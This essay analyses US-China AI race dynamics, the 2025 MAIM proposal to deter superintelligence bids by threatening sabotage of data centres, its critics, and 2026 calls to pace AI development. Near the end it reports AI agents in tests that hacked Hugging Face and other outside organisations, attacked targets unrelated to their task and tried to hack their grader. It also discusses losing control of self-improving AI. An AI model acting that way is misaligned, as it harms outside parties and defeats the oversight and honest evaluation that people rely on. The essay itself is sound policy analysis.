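States' demands in negotiations would be better evidence of which dilemma they think they face. In a trust dilemma, a state mainly needs to know that its rival is complying, while in a prisoner's dilemma an agreement must also penalize cheating. A government that would accept reliable inspections without strong penalties probably sees itself in a trust dilemma. A refusal is weaker evidence, because inspections can expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this problem explains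 why arms control is rare.

Each government also has to judge whether the other sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers consider runaway AI a distant prospect, they may rate the expected harm from a disaster too low for assurances to matter. In Roussel and colleagues' model, China would then race even if it fully trusted the United States to pause. The United States would be wrong to count on Chinese restraint until Beijing took the danger more seriously, so evidence about the danger might have to come before any attempt to build trust.

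## The 2025 proposal to deter AI dominance by threatening sabotage

A state that cannot trust its rival to hold back could instead make sure it can stop that rival. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 and revised in April. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Schmidt is the former Google executive who had predicted Chinese dominance in AI.

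*Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, is the 2025 proposal's name for the standoff it describes. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

### Why rivals would fear either outcome

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* gives the core argument in steps:

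1. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control.
2. If it keeps control, it could undermine its rivals' security.
3. If it loses control, the system could undermine every state's security.
4. Rivals are in danger either way, so they will probably threaten *preventive sabotage*, which means disabling the project before it produces the capability they fear, or carry it out.
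5. A state that expects this may decide not to try.

The argument combines mistrust of a rival's intent with mistrust of its competence, and a promise to be careful addresses only the second. Suppose state A thinks state B has a 50% chance of losing control of a superintelligence and, if B keeps control, a 90% chance of using it to dominate A. A then puts the chance of a terrible outcome at 95%. If B proves that its methods of control are perfect, the figure falls only to 90%. If B instead persuades A that the chance of domination is only 10%, but cannot show that its methods of control work, the figure is still 55%.

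Good intentions are also hard to prove. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that if China were close to superintelligence, the United States would be in grave danger whether or not Beijing could control the system, and might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres.

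The fear of a superintelligence under a rival's control depends on the belief that it would give the rival a decisive advantage. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), Hendrycks concedes that complete power over the world would probably require a way around nuclear deterrence, which he calls "a high bar". He and Khoja think a state with superintelligence could find one, mainly by inventing and fielding new weapons much faster than anyone else. If AI brought only an ordinary military lead, rivals could probably tolerate it, and the case for sabotage would depend mostly on the danger of losing control of the AI.

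### The escalation ladder

A state that decided to stop a rival's project would have several ways to do it, which the authors arrange as a ladder of increasing severity:

| Rung | What the state does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | It finds out what its rival is building and how far the work has gone. |
| Covert sabotage | It secretly spoils the work, so that the project fails or disappoints. |
| Overt cyberattack | It disrupts the project in a way that the rival can see. |
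| Physical attack | It strikes the data centres. |
| Wider hostilities | It threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI. |

The authors consider physical attacks probably unnecessary, but expect that some leaders would contemplate them if milder measures failed. Hendrycks and Khoja also see the milder measures as a way for a state to show that it is increasingly alarmed and willing to go further. Covert sabotage does this badly, because a developer that blames a technical fault for its failed training run learns nothing about where its rival draws the line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that covert sabotage can still deter, because a state planning a bid for dominance knows that somebody may secretly disrupt it.

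In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky had already called for an international halt to the training of powerful AI and written that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Commenters on Hendrycks's post noticed the resemblance to MAIM. Yudkowsky wanted states to use force to uphold an agreement, whereas the simplest form of MAIM needs no agreement, because each state acts for its own survival.

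### A description and a recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM partly as a fact about the world. They call it the default regime, meaning that states will end up in it whether or not they choose it. Their March summary claimed that the world was "already approaching" a dynamic like MAD. In TIME that week, they wrote a little more cautiously that states "may soon enter" one.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals already have the motive and the means for sabotage. They point out that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They add that most AI companies have lax security and that a powerful state could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they need no new orders.

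History offers some support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which also treats the threat of sabotage as a possible default, lists three precedents: Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states will attack a programme they fear. They are weaker evidence about the United States and China, because Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iran and North Korea were much less powerful than the United States. The German case also shows that saboteurs can overestimate the danger. The Allies raided the heavy-water plant in Norway in 1943, after Germany had decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb.

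The proposal is that states should accept this situation and make it safer. The TIME article adds that the United States should improve its ability to carry out cyberattacks, watch foreign AI programmes more closely, and warn rivals that a destabilising project will bring a response.

A reader can accept the paper's description of how states will behave without accepting its recommendation. Someone who expects states to sabotage each other's AI projects might conclude that they should negotiate a ban on such projects at once. The moderator who featured Hendrycks's post on LessWrong admired much of the paper but thought that Hendrycks and his co-authors presented outcomes they wanted as inevitable, in the hope of bringing them about. That is a fair complaint about how the paper argues, but its evidence that data centres are vulnerable does not depend on what they want.

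### Making the standoff more stable

If states did nothing to manage the default deterrence regime, each would have to guess what its rivals were building and what they would tolerate. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore proposes several measures to prevent a mistaken or excessive attack.

Under the proposal, states would agree on the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would also build large data centres far from cities, so that a physical attack would endanger fewer people.

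The proposal also recommends leaving AI projects open to sabotage by rival states. If a state could make its project invulnerable, it could ignore its rivals' threats, and they would have reason to strike before the defences were finished. The proposal calls for companies to protect their models against terrorists and disloyal employees, but advises against trying to keep out a superpower. Doing so could take years, and American companies would lose many of their best researchers, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most of these companies.

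Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state hardens its project and refuses to be open about it, other states will have ample confirmation that it is belligerent. This inference is risky because a state might also harden its data centres out of fear of sabotage, much as a frightened state arms itself in a security dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who prefer deterrence to racing, worry that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

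Transparency would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that merely serves customers. Hendrycks thinks that being able to sabotage a project gives a state leverage to demand this transparency. He suggests that AI systems could do some of the inspections, examining a developer's code and reporting only whether it complied with the rules. This would reduce the risk that inspections expose military secrets. But the paper calls the idea speculative, and each government would have to believe that its rival could not deceive the inspecting AI.

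Joint off-switches would require still more cooperation. They would let states halt a dangerous project without attacking it, but only if the state running it had agreed to install them.

These measures are meant to give a state knowledge of its rival's projects and a reliable way to stop them, so that it doesn't have to guess at the rival's plans. None of them requires the state to believe that its rival means well.

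### Intelligence recursion as the red line

To deter a rival, a state has to give it some idea of what is forbidden. The proposal would forbid *intelligence recursion*, which it defines as fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. The definition excludes AI that merely helps human researchers.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider recursion the most plausible route to dominance, because a developer only a few months ahead might use it to leave everyone else far behind. They quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Recursion is also a plausible way to lose control, since people would supervise very little of the work. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this risk would give even a state's allies cause for alarm.

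Recursion is also a more practical place to draw the line than "AGI". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to attack any project that reached AGI would be too vague to influence anyone. They expect recursion would usually take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to notice and respond. If it took only days, they would want states to agree on an earlier line.

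The definition is clearest at the extremes. A huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation with nobody in charge would meet it, and a programmer using an AI assistant would not. Many companies are likely to move gradually from using assistants to running such fleets. Alibaba's roadmap, for instance, ends with AI that improves itself, but an outsider could not easily tell when people had stopped directing the research.

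*Superintelligence Strategy* does not insist on a permanent ban on recursion. If humanity decides to attempt it, the paper recommends doing so in a controlled setting after long preparation, without the competitive pressure that leads developers to accept high risks.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and Khoja call the nuclear comparison a teaching device and say that the case for MAIM rests on the features of AI itself.

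| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it is meant to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through superintelligence |
| When the other side acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the other side does | Punishes the attacker | Disables the project |
| What each side must preserve | Weapons that can survive a first strike | The ability to detect and disable the rival's project |
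| Must the victim know who was responsible? | Yes, so that it can retaliate | No, because the risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can identify the saboteur |
| How long it is meant to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify each other's conduct |

Hendrycks and his co-authors were less clear about the difference at first. In TIME they wrote that a dangerous project would "provoke retaliation", but by September Hendrycks was stressing that MAIM does not depend on it. He and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

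Tan shows why retaliation would come too late in an AGI race. In his model of a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't attack survives, so the fear of disaster deters it from attacking. Suppose attacking lowers a state's payoff by 10, and nuclear retaliation would lower it by a further 100. If the state has a 90% chance of destroying its enemy's weapons first, it will attack for any prize worth more than about 22. If that chance is only 10%, the prize must be worth more than 1,000. An AGI race has no such deterrent, because the winner would be too strong for anyone to punish.

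MAIM tries to supply a safeguard at an earlier stage. Adding sabotage to the simplest version of Tan's AGI race shows what it could do. Here *I* is again the cost of deployment, *π* the chance that a system is safe, and *D* the cost of a disaster. Let *s* be the chance that the rival can disable A's project in time, and *t* the chance that A can disable the rival's. If A's attempt fails, the rival makes its own. A then deploys if the prize is greater than:

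[*I*/(1 − *s*) + *t*(1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*

With *I* at 10 and *π* at 0.8, as before, the smallest prize that tempts A is:

| Chance that the rival can stop A | Chance that A can stop the rival | If a disaster costs 100 | If a disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 0% | 125 | 125 |
| 0% | 90% | 35 | 237.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 37.5 | 150 |
| 90% | 90% | 147.5 | 350 |

The rival's ability to stop A discourages A because its project will probably be a waste of money. A's ability to stop the rival makes waiting safer. Once A can probably keep the rival from deploying, the size of the disaster no longer cancels out, and a worse disaster gives A more reason to hold back. A has to trust its own ability to find and stop the rival's project, but not the rival's intentions or competence.

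These figures overstate the case for MAIM because they leave out the harm that sabotage itself could do. Any attack might lead to a war that neither side wanted. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (2026), Kluth recalls that the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling called this kind of danger a "threat that leaves something to chance", and applies the phrase to the AI race as a whole.

### Why the authors reject a moratorium and a monopoly

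The paper compares its strategy with three others. One is to leave AI companies alone, which would do nothing to prevent a bid for dominance. The others are a voluntary moratorium and a national project to build superintelligence first.

*Superintelligence Strategy* objects to a voluntary moratorium because any party could break it. Armed forces want some of the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and without inspections each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. If the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, the threat of sabotage could be the penalty for cheating that an agreement needs. The objection therefore applies to unenforceable promises. The most developed form of MAIM, with inspections and agreed limits, would itself be close to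 an enforced moratorium on recursion.

Katzke and Futerman had already warned that rivals might attack a national project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks predicts that rivals would sabotage it destructively. The project's data centres would be easy to find. Many researchers at American companies have family in rival countries, and many others could not get a security clearance. Protecting the project from other superpowers would also slow it so much that the United States might lose its lead.

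*Superintelligence Strategy* still calls for the United States to compete in other ways, such as by making advanced chips at home and building more drones. It also calls for governments to track chips to keep them from terrorists, on the grounds that threats would not deter them.

### Revisions and official reactions

The proposal became narrower between its March and April versions. The March version says that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", while the April revision describes states threatening to sabotage destabilising projects in order to deter them. The change is important because a state that attacks any competitor is fighting for the lead, while one that threatens only the most dangerous projects leaves its rival a safe way to continue.

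In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja defended MAIM against its first critics and set a lower standard for its success. They argued that it could be useful even if it failed to prevent superintelligence, because the threat of sabotage would slow a determined rival and push it towards less risky methods. They also described it more explicitly than before as a temporary arrangement that could lead to enforceable agreements. They wrote that states will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that mutual vulnerability would give them one.

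The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the centre's advocacy arm, urged policymakers to adopt the strategy. By December 2026, however, no government appears to have adopted or rejected MAIM by name, and American policy has mostly run counter to it. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, contrasts the paper's warning with the administration's record. In November 2025 an executive order on the use of AI in science compared its task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order did not announce a bid for superintelligence, but a suspicious rival might interpret it as one. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" when a reporter asked him in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down.

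No government would publish its plans for sabotage, so official silence does not show that states are unprepared. But a threat can deter only those who know about it. Unless governments have warned each other privately, they may already have the means of sabotage but deter each other little.

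## Would the threat of sabotage calm the race or feed it? The dispute since 2025

Researchers began to criticise MAIM within weeks of its publication. Most critics accepted that a state might fear a rival's superintelligence, but doubted that threatening sabotage would make anyone safer. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to four sets of critics in September 2025.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

A state can sabotage a dangerous project in time only if it recognises the danger. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China would often fail to do so. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centres, but Arnold thinks that new algorithms and model designs could matter as much and are harder to see. He points to DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January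 2025, which surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet Union's missile strength, but a state that feared sabotage might do the reverse and spread false reports that it was behind.

Arnold fears the United States could make one of two mistakes. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing scheme, take this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might overlook a real breakthrough and be dominated. Because overlooking a breakthrough looks fatal, a state has reason to risk a mistaken attack.

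A hypothetical example shows how strong that pressure could be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 80% of the time but raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. About 70% of alarms would then be false. A state that considered domination five times as bad as the consequences of attacking would still attack on every alarm if it expected the attack to work. Arnold adds that if each side knows the other reasons this way, each has a motive to strike first.

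Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. In their view, frightened states would attack with or without a doctrine, and agreed limits and inspections would make mistakes rarer. This is a good answer if states would attack by default, but the public record so far shows export controls and ordinary espionage, with no known sabotage of an AI project. If governments would otherwise have left each other's training runs alone, announcing a readiness to sabotage them creates a new danger.

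Arnold's example is also weaker than it looks. DeepSeek surprised American officials by building a good model so cheaply, but a fully automated research effort that ran for months on an enormous number of chips would probably leave more traces.

### A red line that comes late

MAIM's proposed red line is intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is close to the last point at which a state could react. Once AI can do all of a laboratory's research, it may produce a decisive weapon very soon, perhaps within days or weeks.

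An earlier line would be hard to draw. A model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too, whether or not its developer wants that. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often make it more capable after training by giving it better tools. Abecassis also warns of "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney raise the same problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

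Hendrycks and Khoja expect recursion to be slower, and they argue that a line does not have to be exact. American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. If a rival misjudges a vague line in AI, Hendrycks and Khoja expect the first mild acts of sabotage to correct the mistake.

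The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing, because companies automate a little more of their AI research all the time for commercial reasons, while nobody shuts down another country's grid in the course of ordinary business. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI coding agents may already be the early stages of a self-reinforcing process, but no government has publicly treated the use of these agents as crossing a line.

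Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can observe much more easily. He acknowledges that this would also restrict a great deal of harmless AI. A government might also struggle to justify bombing a chip factory years before anyone could use its chips to build a superintelligence.

### Whether sabotage would hurt enough

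RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state. The state would lose its programme whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it may feel that it has nothing to lose by trying.

Tan's model of an AGI race, with sabotage added, helps to show when the threat would deter a state. A state with a 90% chance of being stopped would not spend 10 on an attempt unless the prize was above 125, because the money would probably be wasted. But if the state's companies would have bought most of the chips anyway, the attempt might cost only 1 extra, and any prize above 12.5 would justify it. If the sabotage also destroyed data centres worth 10 to the state's ordinary business, the prize would again have to be above 125.

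A threat therefore deters better if it puts more at risk than the forbidden project. Abecassis describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes the state regret the act even if it succeeds. Deterrence theorists often consider denial more stable. Abecassis doubts that denial would be enough for MAIM, because developers watch their training runs closely and can return to a saved copy after interference. In the simulation exercises he has seen, which he acknowledges are a small sample, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects but never stopped them.

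In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. But if training a leading model still requires a few gigantic sites, a saboteur could ignore most of the other targets.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined rival would have to divert money from research to protecting its project. That is a fair defence of a scheme meant only to gain some years. But they also say that if the rival ignored every warning, other states could justifiably consider "sober next steps". These would presumably be harsher than sabotage, so MAIM would depend on punishment after all.

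The RAND researchers also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description fits a bid for total dominance, and that sabotaging such a bid is self-defence. They would have a strong case against a state that really was making one, but an accused state would deny it, perhaps sincerely, and its accuser would probably have an advanced AI project of its own. Chinese commentators who already regard American safety concerns as a way of holding China back are unlikely to see threats against Chinese data centres as defensive.

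### Whether a state would dare to attack

Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence work. The victim of a nuclear attack can see the missiles coming, knows who launched them, and still has weapons to hit back with, but a victim of AI sabotage might not know who was responsible or be able to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on neither attribution nor retaliation, which answers much of the comparison. Uncertain attribution may even help MAIM, because a state will be more willing to commit sabotage if the victim cannot be sure whom to punish.

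But Wildeford and Delaney also argue that the victim could deter the saboteur. In a 2018 review of nuclear policy, the United States declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as evidence that vague threats protect the power grid. If they are right, such warnings could also protect American data centres from the Chinese cyberattacks that MAIM relies on.

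The critics also question whether any state would gain enough from superintelligence to make an attack worth the risk. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that China was only about six months behind the United States, could probably steal American models, and could protect enough of its nuclear weapons to keep its deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one.

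Other researchers are sceptical too. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If they are right, states have little need for MAIM. But a state that wrongly believed superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage could still attack, and Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality.

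Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, later tried to put numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. | 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months. | 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. | 60% |

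Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that such dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But his definition of the second step already includes a delay of that length, so the chance is 42%, the product of the first two steps alone. The 25% is better understood as the chance that the United States also backs down. It is a personal judgement, but it suggests that MAIM has enough chance of working to be taken seriously, even if it would probably fail.

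### When a training run fails

Even if the threat of sabotage restrained rivals, it could change how they explained their own setbacks. No such case is publicly known, so the following scenario is an inference.

Large training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, and attributed most of them to faulty hardware. Most interruptions do little harm, because the developer can restart from a saved copy. But sometimes a model turns out worse than expected, and nobody is sure why. Covert sabotage would aim to produce these same results.

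Suppose that 20% of developer A's training runs disappoint if nobody interferes, and 60% do if rival B sabotages them. How A interprets a failure then depends heavily on what it already believed about B:

| A's belief beforehand that B is sabotaging its runs | After one failure | After two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, because B has made no threats | 14% | 32% |
| 30%, because B has threatened sabotage | 56% | 79% |

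B may have done nothing in either case. Its threat has to be believable to deter A, but the more A believes it, the more readily A will blame B for an accident. B's denial would not help much, since a saboteur would deny it too. If A secretly disrupted one of B's projects in return, B would know it had not started the conflict and conclude that A was the aggressor.

A good investigation could interrupt this process. Engineers keep detailed records of training runs, and if they find a broken chip or a mistake in the code, A's suspicion should fall. But a skilled saboteur would try to imitate such faults, so a victim can also mistake sabotage for an accident. When the computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, Iranian engineers reportedly blamed bad parts or their own errors at first.

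MAIM's escalation ladder does not remove this problem, because it places covert sabotage before open attacks, which a victim could hardly misunderstand. The most ambiguous acts would therefore come early in a crisis, when each side most needs to know what the other is doing.

### Protection that looks like preparation

A developer that feared sabotage might spread its computers over many sites or move them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state does this and also refuses to be open about its work, it amply confirms that it is belligerent.

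Some RAND researchers recommend protecting AI projects. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse, defend and duplicate parts of its AI infrastructure, and both countries to promise not to attack each other's. He argues that MAIM reverses Cold War logic, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and to avoid disrupting American progress.

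The same underground data centre could therefore look like a reasonable precaution to its owner and a bid for dominance to its rival. Iran's enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow caused this kind of disagreement. When Western governments revealed the plant in 2009, they said its size and secrecy did not fit a peaceful programme. Iran said it put the plant there to protect it from attack. Iran may have wanted both a weapon and protection, since a state that wants a weapon expects others to try to stop it.

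Which advice is better depends largely on whether superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. A protected nuclear missile lets a state punish an attacker but does not disarm anyone. If a protected AI project could produce a way to disarm everyone else, protecting it would reassure its owner but alarm its rivals. If progress is as gradual and uneven as Mazarr expects, rivals would have less to fear from a protected project, and each side could calm down once its own projects were safe from sabotage. Even then, the promises he proposes would do little by themselves because, as he admits, the two countries trust each other too little.

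Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative, in which the United States hardens its projects, conceals their progress and commits itself to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements. The strategy would leave China to guess at American intentions with even less information than it has now.

### Would the threat bring in inspectors?

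Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's (2025) strongest claim about mistrust is that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. If inspections worked, rivals would eventually learn what they don't know about each other's safety practices.

Abecassis calls the argument circular. To threaten sabotage whenever a rival crosses a line, a state must be able to detect the crossing, but the inspections that would let it do so are supposed to result from the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets unconnected with dangerous AI. But states have reason to resist such blackmail, and Abecassis thinks information obtained this way would need the closest scrutiny.

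A state could partly escape this circularity by treating a refusal to admit inspectors as grounds for sabotage. It would need to know only that the rival had refused, not what was inside the data centre. This could work with a rival that had nothing to hide and could safely admit inspectors. But a harmless rival might refuse because inspectors would learn its commercial secrets or where best to attack, and it would then be sabotaged for protecting itself.

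The threat must also include a believable promise to leave a rival alone if it complies. In November 2002, under threat of an American invasion, Iraq let United Nations weapons inspectors return. By the following March they had found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the American government did not trust their findings and invaded. No stockpiles turned up afterwards. Under MAIM, a rival likewise has little reason to accept inspections unless it trusts that they will spare it an attack.

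### What earlier preventive attacks achieved

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would supply Iraq with plutonium for a bomb. Defenders of the raid argue that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid prompted Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme in earnest, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult route. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a far larger effort than foreign governments had suspected. The raid may have made Iraq more determined to build a bomb and made its work harder to monitor.

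Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, shows the limits of covert sabotage. It destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Abecassis estimates that it reached about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. American officials reportedly believed that the wider campaign of cyberattacks had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Sceptics noted that Iran soon replaced the machines and that its output of enriched uranium kept rising.

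In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Natanz and Fordow. President Trump said that the American strikes had obliterated them. The Pentagon's intelligence agency initially estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only months, and the Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years. Outsiders also knew less about the program after the attacks, because Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

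That September, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the "ongoing" American effort against Iran. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were in open conflict again. If sabotage of AI projects followed the same pattern, it would have to be repeated, and each attack would give the victim another reason to hide its next project. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so its case offers little guidance on what risks the United States and China would take against each other.

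The American debate about China's first atomic bomb is closer in that respect, since China was a large country and the Soviet Union might have come to its aid. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman ask Khrushchev whether he would help stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. State Department planners concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power less than many feared, and in September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its bomb a month later. Historians still disagree about how seriously Kennedy considered using force.

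The United States tolerated a Chinese bomb, and within eight years President Nixon visited Beijing. Its restraint supports Wildeford and Delaney's doubt that states would carry out such attacks against a major power. But American officials had decided that China's bomb would not be decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that leaders who expected a superintelligence to overcome their nuclear deterrent would not show the same restraint.

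### Would states go to war over AI?

Research on preventive war makes a similar point. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what could tempt a state to use force to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, in his newsletter, Import AI. His answer to whether the race makes war more likely was "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

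Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who regard superintelligence as science fiction to be less likely to start a preventive war over it. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, but think either might accept the risk if the other's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. MAIM can deter only if leaders take superintelligence seriously, and Delaney lists steps that supporters of MAIM might favour, including raising China's concern about racing to superintelligence. Those steps could make a threat of sabotage more credible, but they would also weaken the disbelief that now helps to prevent war.

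Some of that disbelief may already be fading in Washington. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) published a report by Jacob Stokes on how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. Yet according to press accounts, Stokes thinks that if China made a surprise breakthrough, the United States should consider military strikes on the data centres involved, even before China had achieved AGI. A state can evidently consider a preventive attack without being sure that its rival's lead would be decisive.

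In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Wildeford and Delaney's critique had earlier described missile attacks on data centres as beyond the pale. Neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, and the fighting had already begun, so the attack is weak evidence that Washington or Beijing would dare to strike the other's data centres in peacetime.

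## Calls to slow down and the replies to them, July to December 2026

While researchers argued over whether threats of sabotage could restrain AI developers, some developers began asking for restraint themselves. The replies are a rough test of how much mistrust matters. People who refuse to slow down because safety costs too much should talk about expense and lost products, while those who refuse out of mistrust should talk about what a rival would do. The two reasons overlap when the objection is to losing time, since a delay does most harm if someone else uses it to get ahead.

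### From the July incidents to Amodei's essay

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. On 28 July, AI company employees published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the same phrase for the plan in his essay of 12 September.

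Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He didn't propose to stop training models. His plan had three steps:

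1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators continuing access, like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

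Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but the rest of the plan needed partners. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes possible agreements with China, from a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI to a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought a broad agreement to slow all AI development would be much harder, because the temptation to cheat could be enormous.

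He also wanted to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". He argued that if American companies slowed down more than their lead allowed, Chinese projects might overtake them and endanger national security. He therefore proposed tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against theft of American models. Kumari reports that he expected such measures to widen the lead over the next three to five years.

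### What other AI leaders said

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Their agreement is striking because Musk had taken Altman to court and had once feared a victory for Hassabis, though endorsing an essay commits them to little.

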